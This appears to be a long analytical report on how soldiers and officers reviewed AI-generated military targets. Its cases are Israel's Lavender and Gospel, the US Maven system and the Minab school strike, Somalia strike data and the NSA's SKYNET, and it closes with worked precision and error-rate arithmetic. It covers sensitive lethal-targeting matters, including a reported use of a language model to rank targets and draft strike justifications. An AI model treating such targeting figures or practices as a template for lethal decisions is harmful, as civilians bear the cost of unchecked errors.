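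According to Kingsley, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, starting in November 2023. Israeli Air Force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but according to internal assessments, little or nothing happened for at least several weeks. A reviewer who saw only the estimate of eight people would have had no reason to delay the strike.

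### How analysts reviewed the Gospel's buildings

Much less testimony exists about how analysts reviewed the buildings and other structures that the Gospel suggested. In the NZ Herald text, Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, says analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine, once activated, produced 100 a day. He was comparing how fast the army found targets, not how many it bombed.

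The army said on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. By mid-December its forces had struck more than 22,000 targets of all kinds, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). These totals don't prove that nobody could have checked the targets properly, though critics often cite them as proof. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target factory early in the war, so 12,000 targets in under four weeks comes to one or two a day for each soldier. If most of the soldiers were vetting targets and approved most of what they saw, they could have spent hours on many of these buildings. Nobody outside the army knows whether they did, or what they examined.

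### Arguments inside the army

Some Israeli officers had worried about the quality of review for years before the war. Former commanders told the Washington Post that they had met to discuss what they called a "religious attitude toward AI" in Unit 8200. An internal audit found that some of the unit's Arabic software misinterpreted important slang. Another found that a language tool's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. Three people said that the unit had meanwhile cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI.

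Access to the evidence also depended on a person's position. An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information that led to it. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former senior official was not sure that even the person preparing the report knew. Commanders could therefore approve a recommendation without realising they should ask how the software had produced it.

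### The military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of what the officers said. In its reply to the Guardian, it calls Lavender simply a database and says its directives require analysts to examine targets independently. It denies having any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one, and it rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

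The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture about ranking people and setting a threshold. Three people also told the Washington Post that Lavender scores each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group. But the word "database" may be accurate, though incomplete, because a database can store a score for each person. Kingsley, drawing on 16 soldiers and officials, also describes Lavender as one of several databases, which list the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants.

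The directive could exist as the military says, and officers could still have ignored it. The accounts conflict more directly over whether the army allowed them to. +972 Magazine's sources say that the army approved the lists and dropped the requirement to check what they were based on. The military told the New York Times that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied solely on Lavender. Superiors could do that only if they knew what the analyst had relied on, and the Washington Post's sources say that reports to senior commanders did not show this.

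Some of the officers' claims are better supported than others. The New York Times reviewed military orders on how many civilians officers could put at risk, and confirmed their content with officers familiar with them. The published accounts cite no such document for the general approval of Lavender's lists, and nobody has released the sample behind the 90% figure, so both claims rest on testimony. Several officers gave similar accounts in separate investigations, which makes the claims more believable, but nearly all of them are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether some of them spoke to more than one newspaper.

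The military also says that it assesses expected civilian harm for each target individually. +972 Magazine's sources describe a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilians for any junior fighter. The limit doesn't rule out individual estimates, since an officer could estimate the number of people in each house and compare it with the limit. But the sources say that nobody then weighed the particular fighter's importance against those lives, which contradicts the military's account.

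Even a confirmed mistake may reveal little about the software. In November 2023, an Israeli strike in Lebanon killed three sisters aged 10, 12 and 14 and their grandmother as they fled in a car. An Israeli intelligence officer says in Associated Press' *Concern grows as Israel uses US-made AI models during war* that people in the target room would have made the decision, and that the error could have arisen at any point. Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) report in *AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare* that a military spokesperson denied that AI systems were used during the strike itself, but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

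### Officers who defended the practice

Some of the sources who described the short check to +972 Magazine also defended it. One said that a junior militant, unlike a senior commander, was not worth an intelligence officer's time. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he said, and he accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October.

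Amy Neustein made this case more broadly in a 2026 opinion piece for Israel National News, which Lebanon24 summarised. She argued that American intelligence agencies had almost two decades in Afghanistan to study their targets, while Israel had hostages to recover and allies pressing it to finish quickly. She added that human analysts make mistakes and have biases too.

The army could not have built a full case in a few weeks against each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender marked at its peak, but it could have spent more than 20 seconds checking each one. If the 300 soldiers in the target factory had worked 12-hour shifts and spent an hour on each name, they would have finished in a little over ten days. They had other work, and an hour would not always have been enough, but it would have given someone time to listen to several calls or open a spreadsheet called "finals". B.'s workload is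 also a reason to doubt that the check had to be so short, since 60 names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes.

B.'s argument is stronger when he compares the software with the people who were available. In 2026, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published testimony from former intelligence personnel, which Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarised. One of them said that reservists in the Targeting Directorate who had never served in intelligence looked for minor targets and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. He said that some of the people they marked were fighters and others were not. A hurried reservist judging people by their Facebook pages might well do worse than Lavender. That would be a reason to train the reservist or have a second person check the result, but it does little to justify approving Lavender's names without looking at the evidence.

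### What the army recorded afterwards

Soldiers continued to come forward in 2026. *Naza*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor about the army's methods in Gaza, won the special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September, according to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org. Abraham also wrote the original Lavender investigation, so the film adds testimony but is not an independent check on his earlier reporting.

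A new investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call claims that the army recorded as a "terrorist" everyone whom the algorithm had marked and a strike had killed. The claim was relayed by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, whose coverage is openly hostile to Israel. The same report says that by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes. Eleven officers had already told Kingsley that the army rarely tried to count dead civilians even when it reviewed a strike. If the claim about the records is true, they would list the taxi driver with the second-hand phone as a dead militant, and anyone who later used them to measure Lavender's accuracy would count him as a correctly identified target.

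## What did reviewers check in United States strikes?

There is much less first-hand testimony about target review in the United States military than in Israel's. Public knowledge comes largely from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of the 2026 book *Project Maven*, from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to journalists, and from groups that count civilian deaths. Israeli officers say Lavender scores people, while the Maven Smart System gathers many sources of intelligence on one map. The best-documented mistake in a campaign that used Maven began with an old database entry about a building.

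### What the operator sees

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the map and planning tools that officers use. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other companies made the models that recognise objects in images and video.

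In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compares the display to "Google Earth for war". White dots cover a map, and each carries details such as its coordinates and elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile. The military has more than 25,000 accounts on the system. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), a summary of a television interview with Manson, gives her count of more than 179 data feeds into the system.

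A dot's coordinates are measurements, but its "hostile" label is a conclusion that may have come from an analyst last week, a model this morning or a database entry from years ago. If the building on the market street appeared as a hostile dot, the operator would need to know where the label came from and when before deciding how far to trust it.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the software can also suggest possible targets and help staff rank the ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions required. Officers plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days.

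The closest American counterpart to B.'s testimony is Manson's story about an army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but later changed his mind. Eventually he was clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is a secondhand account of one soldier's experience, and accepting a potential target does not order a strike on it. The military says a commander always makes the final decision, but a commander who relies on a brief would probably know no more than the targeter about why the machine had flagged a target.

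### What language models added

Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military connected language models to it, and 5,000 with them. One of the models is Claude, made by Anthropic, which has since fallen out publicly with the Pentagon.

Accounts of what Claude does differ. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents, and that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Military Times reports, without naming a source, that Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A summary can leave out facts, but a drafted justification would add a further risk, because its purpose is to support the strike and it would repeat any false description in the file.

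The 5,000 figure is the most Maven could process in a day, and "process" is a vague word. By the thirty-second day of the war with Iran, the Trump administration claimed to have struck 11,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day, so most of what Maven could process in a day never became a strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, but "supported" could mean anything from finding the target to matching it with a bomb.

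The figures are more useful for estimating the reviewers' workload. At ten minutes per nomination, reviewing 1,000 a day would take about 14 people working 12-hour shifts, and reviewing 5,000 would take about 70. Language models can shorten the reading, but if nominations rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a day and the number of reviewers stays the same, each nomination gets a fifth of the time.

A popular claim about Maven is that 20 people using it can do the work of 2,000. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed an even larger gain in a March 2026 Bloomberg interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that planning about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If everyone worked 12 hours a day with no days off, that would be at least 100 hours of work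 per target in the earlier war and five minutes in the later one.

Sankar sells the software, his numbers are round, and he was talking about planning, so other people may have spent much longer on the same targets. Still, he offered the comparison as praise, and it measures how much labour the software saved. It doesn't show which parts of the old work were clerical and which involved someone noticing that a file looked odd.

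### How often does the software recognise an object?

The most quoted accuracy figure for Maven is about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times traces it to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In the same data, the software's accuracy was below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Published accounts of the Iran war give no newer figure, and models may have improved a good deal since 2024.

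Maven's models improved after the first generation, which detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Manson told Democracy Now! that an object might take up as few as three pixels. Experienced screeners of drone video could tell a weapon on somebody's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the algorithms could not. The project was meant to distinguish men, women and children, but in one early case Microsoft gave up on finer categories and had its model sort everything into people and vehicles.

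Manson dates much of the later progress to the war in Ukraine. In 2022, the United States began sending Ukrainian forces "points of interest". In one case the Americans reported what they believed was a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

The gap between 60% and 84% is a good argument for having a person look at the image, but an operator who clicks "accept" without opening it adds nothing to the software's 60%.

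The confidence score beside the label may also be unreliable. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system, separate from Maven, was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed this, blamed the training data.

These numbers all concern recognising whether the thing in an image is a truck, a launcher or a person. Even if a system recognised every truck correctly, its users could still attack the wrong one.

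Something like this may have happened in Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the people inside as three farm labourers going home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

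If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not determine who was in it or why they were driving there. A vehicle approaching during such a raid might well be attacking, and the commander had very little time to find out. Because his own people had missed the vehicle, the detection also looked like a discovery.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Weapons analysts identified the missiles from fragments, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, and Iran has no Tomahawks.

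The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. An IRGC naval installation was still less than 100 yards away. Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the installation appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times.

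The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its sources, all anonymous, include officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and more than two dozen other people. It reports that builders had finished the walls and separate entrances at the school by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

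In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. That database continued to list the school as a Guards facility.

War planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the naval branch of the Guards was a high priority. The school's entry went into Maven with the other candidate targets and was among those recommended for the first day. Sources who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

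The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. This is slightly puzzling because an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground, which were visible in commercial pictures a year earlier. Either the image was older than reported, or it showed signs of a school and nobody recognised them. A newer image would have solved the first problem, but staff might still have missed the signs.

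### The checks before the strike

The school was a deliberate target, so in principle staff had years to examine it. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, say it was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers could review. They say staff would have removed it from the list if anyone had identified the building as a school.

Human reviewers would normally also look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who noticed an anomaly would commonly ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Whether anyone asked for this at Minab is unknown.

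The order of these steps is a weakness. Comparing images is the check most likely to reveal that a site has changed, but staff do it only when a reviewer already suspects a problem, and a reviewer whose old picture matches an old description has no reason to suspect one.

After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is present and propose less dangerous ways of striking. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab target, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews were never compulsory, but they had become routine.

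The Los Angeles Times piece says it is unclear whether their review would have raised doubts. It probably would have if they had done the mapping properly, because the school beside the naval base was easy to find. A Reuters investigation found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. It also appeared in Iranian business listings.

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence about a target, according to officials involved in the inquiry. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but add that users often come to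 expect such tools to do things that the contract does not promise.

The staff at Central Command seem to have trusted a check that did not exist. This differs from trusting a bad recommendation, which psychologists call automation bias, though the two could look the same from outside because in both cases a person sees no warning and moves on. A warning about automation bias might not have helped someone who sincerely believed that another part of the system had already looked for old data, but an on-screen note that nobody had verified the entry since 2019 might have.

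After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. An anonymous source says it has already caught some. Such checks are limited to the records they can search, so if the feature searches only the main database, it would still miss a note like the one from 2019.

### Bad data or too little time?

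In the weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI. More than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Albergotti's sources instead blamed the large human workforce that gathers intelligence and studies satellite photographs for target lists. RUSI largely agreed. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly gone to the coordinates they were given.

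There is good evidence for this view. People created the false entry and failed to correct it for years. No published finding suggests that an image model misidentified a playground as a barracks or that Claude fabricated a naval headquarters. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare images and search the internet faster than people can. That is plausible for software designed to do so, but the software Central Command used had the false entry and, as far as anyone has reported, did not flag it.

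The other view is that the pace of the campaign left no time to find the error. The administration ordered an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials in the inquiry said the order left less time to finalise targets. They also said that in earlier conflicts staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and judge how each target served the operation's aims, while with Maven this took several minutes. RUSI also thinks the deeper danger is that armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed.

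One objection to blaming time pressure is that the error survived for about nine years when nobody was in a hurry. Analysts could have noticed the football pitch at any time in 2018. If the 2016 standards' five-year limit for revalidating target graphics was still in force, an image from 2019 was already overdue for revalidation when the planners used it. More time in the last days before the war would have helped only if somebody had used it to get a new image or search for the address.

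It is unclear whether the hours that Maven saved had ever protected anyone. Some of that time surely went on copying coordinates between programs, but a person who assembles a target list by hand also reads the entries, and may know that a base has closed or moved. When software produces the list in minutes, somebody has to schedule that reading as a separate task.

The two explanations are compatible. The school was on the target list because its record had been neglected, and the rush, the staff cuts and the misplaced trust in Maven explain why nobody took it off. Cleaning up the database would not be enough, because a database covering thousands of buildings in a foreign country will always contain some errors, and reviewers exist to catch them. A slower campaign might not have spared the school either, since the record had already gone uncorrected for years before the war.

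Minab is also a harder case for defenders of human review than the 20-second check in Gaza. There, B. had very little time for each name and a score that B. could not interpret. The reviewers at Central Command had a building with a fixed address, and they could have found the contrary evidence in public sources outside the file without understanding an algorithm.

### What the investigations have found

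The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. In June he told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the missiles were American. A preliminary review had reached the same conclusion by early March, and a full investigation began that month. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had postponed a related review of the intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).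 By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months.

The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike remained unpublished in October. Advisers to Hegseth had told staff they intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing and that there was nothing to announce. Until the report is published, the account of overreliance on Maven rests on anonymous officials who had direct knowledge but chose what to disclose. Readers also cannot see how much weight the report gives to each cause.

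The only detailed official findings so far come from the United Nations. On 17 September its Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that American forces aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit it by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). This is compatible with the Pentagon officials' account, in which the forces aimed at the building because they believed it was a military facility.

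The UN mission also found that the Americans had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If so, the planners had at least one recent piece of information as well as the old entry. A reviewer could have taken the tip as corroboration of the entry, since a commander would plausibly be at a Guards facility, but a man's location is weak evidence of what the building next to him is used for.

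The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and judged that the failure to verify went beyond negligence, because the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

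The number of deaths is still uncertain. The UN mission's figure is at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Reuters, citing Iranian officials, also gives more than 150, including around 120 schoolchildren. Higher counts came from Military Times (at least 168, reported in March and citing UN and Iranian officials), Democracy Now! (over 170) and RUSI (nearly 200). The figures of 150 to 156 come from later and longer investigations and are probably the best available.

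### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

One notorious strike is not enough evidence to tell whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. In November 2026, Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept, an American news site, tried to address that question with data from Somalia, where the United States had been fighting the militant group al-Shabaab for more than a decade.

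Manson reports that in December 2017 Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that American special forces used. Its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of the software, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Afghanistan. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the analysis, compares the two years before the software arrived with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny gives the numbers.

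| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the first two. Deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the added strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 occurred because strikes were deadlier on average.

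This second part of the increase could easily be due to chance. Only about nine of the earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians. If four more had, the two periods would have had almost the same rate.

Counts of civilian deaths from American strikes in Somalia are uncertain. Airwars rates an incident as "fair" when two or more credible sources support the claim of civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2020). An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that meet this standard or that American forces confirmed. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for four of those years, so it presumably includes weaker or newer reports. American forces had confirmed only five deaths in the whole campaign. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* cautions that a broad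 count could attribute other countries' strikes to the United States, because several armed forces operate in Somalia.

Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm from each one, or both. Most of the "before" period fell under the stricter rules, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the policy changes.

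In a strike from the "after" period, on 1 April 2018, members of a special operations task force watched live video of a pickup truck and logged every "adult male" who got in or out. They mistook Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, for one man and killed them both. The Intercept obtained the military's inquiry and reported in *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) that it described confusion and inexperience among the staff but found that they had followed standard procedures. The article does not mention Maven. The reviewers had spent months developing the target and had watched the raw footage for hours, but they still misread it, and a model that could label figures only as "person" would not have corrected their mistake.

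The data therefore do not show that Maven made strikes more or less precise, and Shabibi says there is no evidence that it made them more precise. He acknowledges that establishing AI's role from a large sample is nearly impossible, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that its technology is "critical" to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

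It may be impossible to find out what reviewers checked even in a single strike. In February 2024 the United States bombed militias in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's computer vision had helped to identify the targets. The military later admitted that the attacks had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. By then, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a Russian-language report from Latvia, the military could no longer say whether anyone had used AI in the strike that killed him. Without a record of whether AI was used, an investigator cannot establish what the software flagged or whether the person who accepted the target looked at the image.

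## How many wrong targets get past a review?

No army has published records that show how many wrong nominations its reviewers approve. The number depends on how rare real targets are, where officers set the threshold, how many wrong nominations the reviewers catch, and how many right ones they reject. Simple arithmetic shows how much each factor matters.

### Rare targets produce many false alarms

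In an invented example, an army scores 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are militants. Its system finds 90% of the militants and wrongly marks 1% of everyone else. It therefore correctly nominates 27,000 militants and wrongly nominates 9,700 of the other 970,000 adults. Its precision, the share of nominations that are correct, is 27,000 out of 36,700, or about 74%.

The system wrongly nominates 1% of civilians, but civilians make up 26% of the names on its list. These two figures are easy to confuse. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores the base rate, the share of militants in the whole population. If only 3,000 of the adults were militants, the same system would nominate 2,700 of them and 9,970 civilians, and its precision would fall to 21%.

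Officers can trade precision for quantity by moving the threshold. The table continues the invented example.

| Threshold | Militants marked | Others marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 (60%) | 970 (0.1%) | 95% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 74% |
| Low | 28,500 (95%) | 29,100 (3%) | 49% |

The 49% precision is an average over the whole list. Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 1,500 militants and 19,400 other people, so about 13 of every 14 added names are wrong. If officers have already attacked the people with higher scores and lower the threshold because they need more targets, as B. said his colleagues did with Lavender, they will work through the added names next. The real proportions are unknown. But if people with higher scores are at all more likely to be militants, the added names must be wrong more often than the ones above them, and they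 need a stricter review.

### SKYNET

Some of the few public error rates for a system of this kind come from SKYNET, a programme in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched Pakistani phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. Edward Snowden leaked the agency's slides, dated June 2012, and The Intercept published them in *SKYNET* (2015).

The analysts had data on about 55 million phones and knew of seven used by couriers. They held back one courier phone at a time, trained a model on the rest, and tested whether it could tell the held-back phone from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. Their first method compared each phone with the average courier phone. It wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones when the threshold was low enough to find half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees,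 reduced this to 0.18%. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%.

A 0.18% rate across 55 million phones gives about 99,000 false alarms, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* The lower rate gives 4,400. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* gives 15,000 because it applies the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population rather than only to the phones the NSA scored.

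Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If they used 100 of the 55 million phones, the improved model would have found 50 of them and flagged 4,400 other phones, so only about 1% of the flagged phones would have belonged to couriers. If they used 1,000, that share would have been about 10%. Both estimates rely on very little data, since the 0.008% false alarm rate represents eight test phones and the 50% detection rate represents three or four of seven couriers.

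The agency also checked how many of the 100 highest-scoring phones it was already watching. It was watching six, compared with an average of 0.13 for a random selection. The analysts called this a 46-fold improvement, which is fair, but the owners of the other 94 phones could have been undiscovered couriers or people who travelled a lot for other reasons.

One top-scoring phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015), the slide about him gave a terrorist watch list number and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. He "absolutely" denied being a member. The government had apparently listed him before SKYNET scored him, so an analyst who looked him up would have found an official record that agreed with the score. The same slide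 named his employer, and his job suggests an innocent reason for his travel and contacts.

### Did SKYNET select people to kill?

In 2014 Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said, "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, not what people said. An Ars Technica article, quoted in *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), connected his remark with the SKYNET slides and suggested that many of the dead may have been innocent. According to SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, one of the article's sources, Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, later said that the algorithm was good but that the NSA had trained it on too few, unrepresentative examples and tested it inadequately.

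Ball's criticism of the test is persuasive, but thousands of false alarms do not mean thousands of deaths. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, officials probably did not use SKYNET alone to select targets, and it was more likely one of several sources of intelligence. A second set of slides, ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), gives this view some support. It lists "analytic triage" among the programme's processes, which suggests that people sorted through the results.

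The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used information about the people SKYNET identified. Zaidan and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the government because they believed they were on a list of people it might kill. The trial judge found the link between SKYNET and any such list speculative. In 2021 an appeals court dismissed Kareem's case for lack of standing, meaning he had not shown an injury the court could consider (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Although the slides are good evidence of how many false alarms such a system can produce, they are therefore weak evidence of whether its output led to any deaths.

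### What the 90% sample can prove

The 90% figure for Lavender, from the Israeli army's manual check of several hundred names, is more useful than SKYNET's false alarm rate because it directly estimates precision, the share of flagged people who were militants. Precision already reflects the base rate. If the checkers drew names at random and judged each one correctly, they did not need to know how many militants lived in Gaza.

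The exact size of the sample is not public. Suppose it was 300 names, of which 270 were right. The usual 95% confidence interval, the range that allows for the luck of the draw, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share that was right and *n* is the number of names. Here that is 0.9 ± 0.034, or roughly 87% to 93%. For a list of 37,000 names, it would mean between about 2,400 and 5,000 wrong nominations.

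A sample of a few hundred names is enough to estimate the share of wrong names fairly precisely, but only for the list it came from. The share was probably higher when Lavender's list peaked at 37,000 if officers were then using a lower threshold or a broader definition of a Hamas operative than when they took the sample. The estimate also goes out of date as phones change hands.

An average can also hide complete failure on one group. If 30 of the 300 people in the sample were rescue workers, and the system was wrong about all 30 but right about everyone else, it would still score 90%.

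The precision estimated from the sample is also reliable only if the checkers had better evidence than the model. Suppose that 60 of the 300 names were wrong, but the checkers used the same call records as the model and found only half of the errors. They would report 30 errors and a precision of 90%, when the true figure was 80%. The published accounts do not describe what evidence the checkers used.

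It is also unclear what counted as correct. The reported test was "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also governed Gaza and employed its police. A checker could correctly confirm that a police officer was affiliated with Hamas without establishing that he was a fighter.

### The wrong share after review

Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong before the review. The reviewer's catch rate, *d*, is the share of those wrong nominations that he rejects, and *r* is the share of right nominations that he rejects by mistake. After the review,

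wrong share = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

The top line is the wrong nominations that he approves, and the bottom line is everything that he approves.

If *e* is 0.1, 100 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong. A hurried reviewer who has a catch rate of 0.1 and never rejects a real militant approves 90 wrong names and 900 right ones, so the share of wrong names falls only from 10% to 9.1%. A careful reviewer who has a catch rate of 0.8 but also rejects a tenth of the real militants approves 20 wrong names and 810 right ones, which lowers the share to 2.4%.

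The next table applies the same two reviewers to the middle and low thresholds in the earlier example.

| Wrong share before review | After the hurried review | After the careful review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 26% | 24% | 7.4% |
| 51% | 48% | 18% |

At the low threshold, even the careful reviewer approves a list in which nearly one-fifth of the targets are wrong. An army that lowers its threshold without improving its review will strike more wrong targets.

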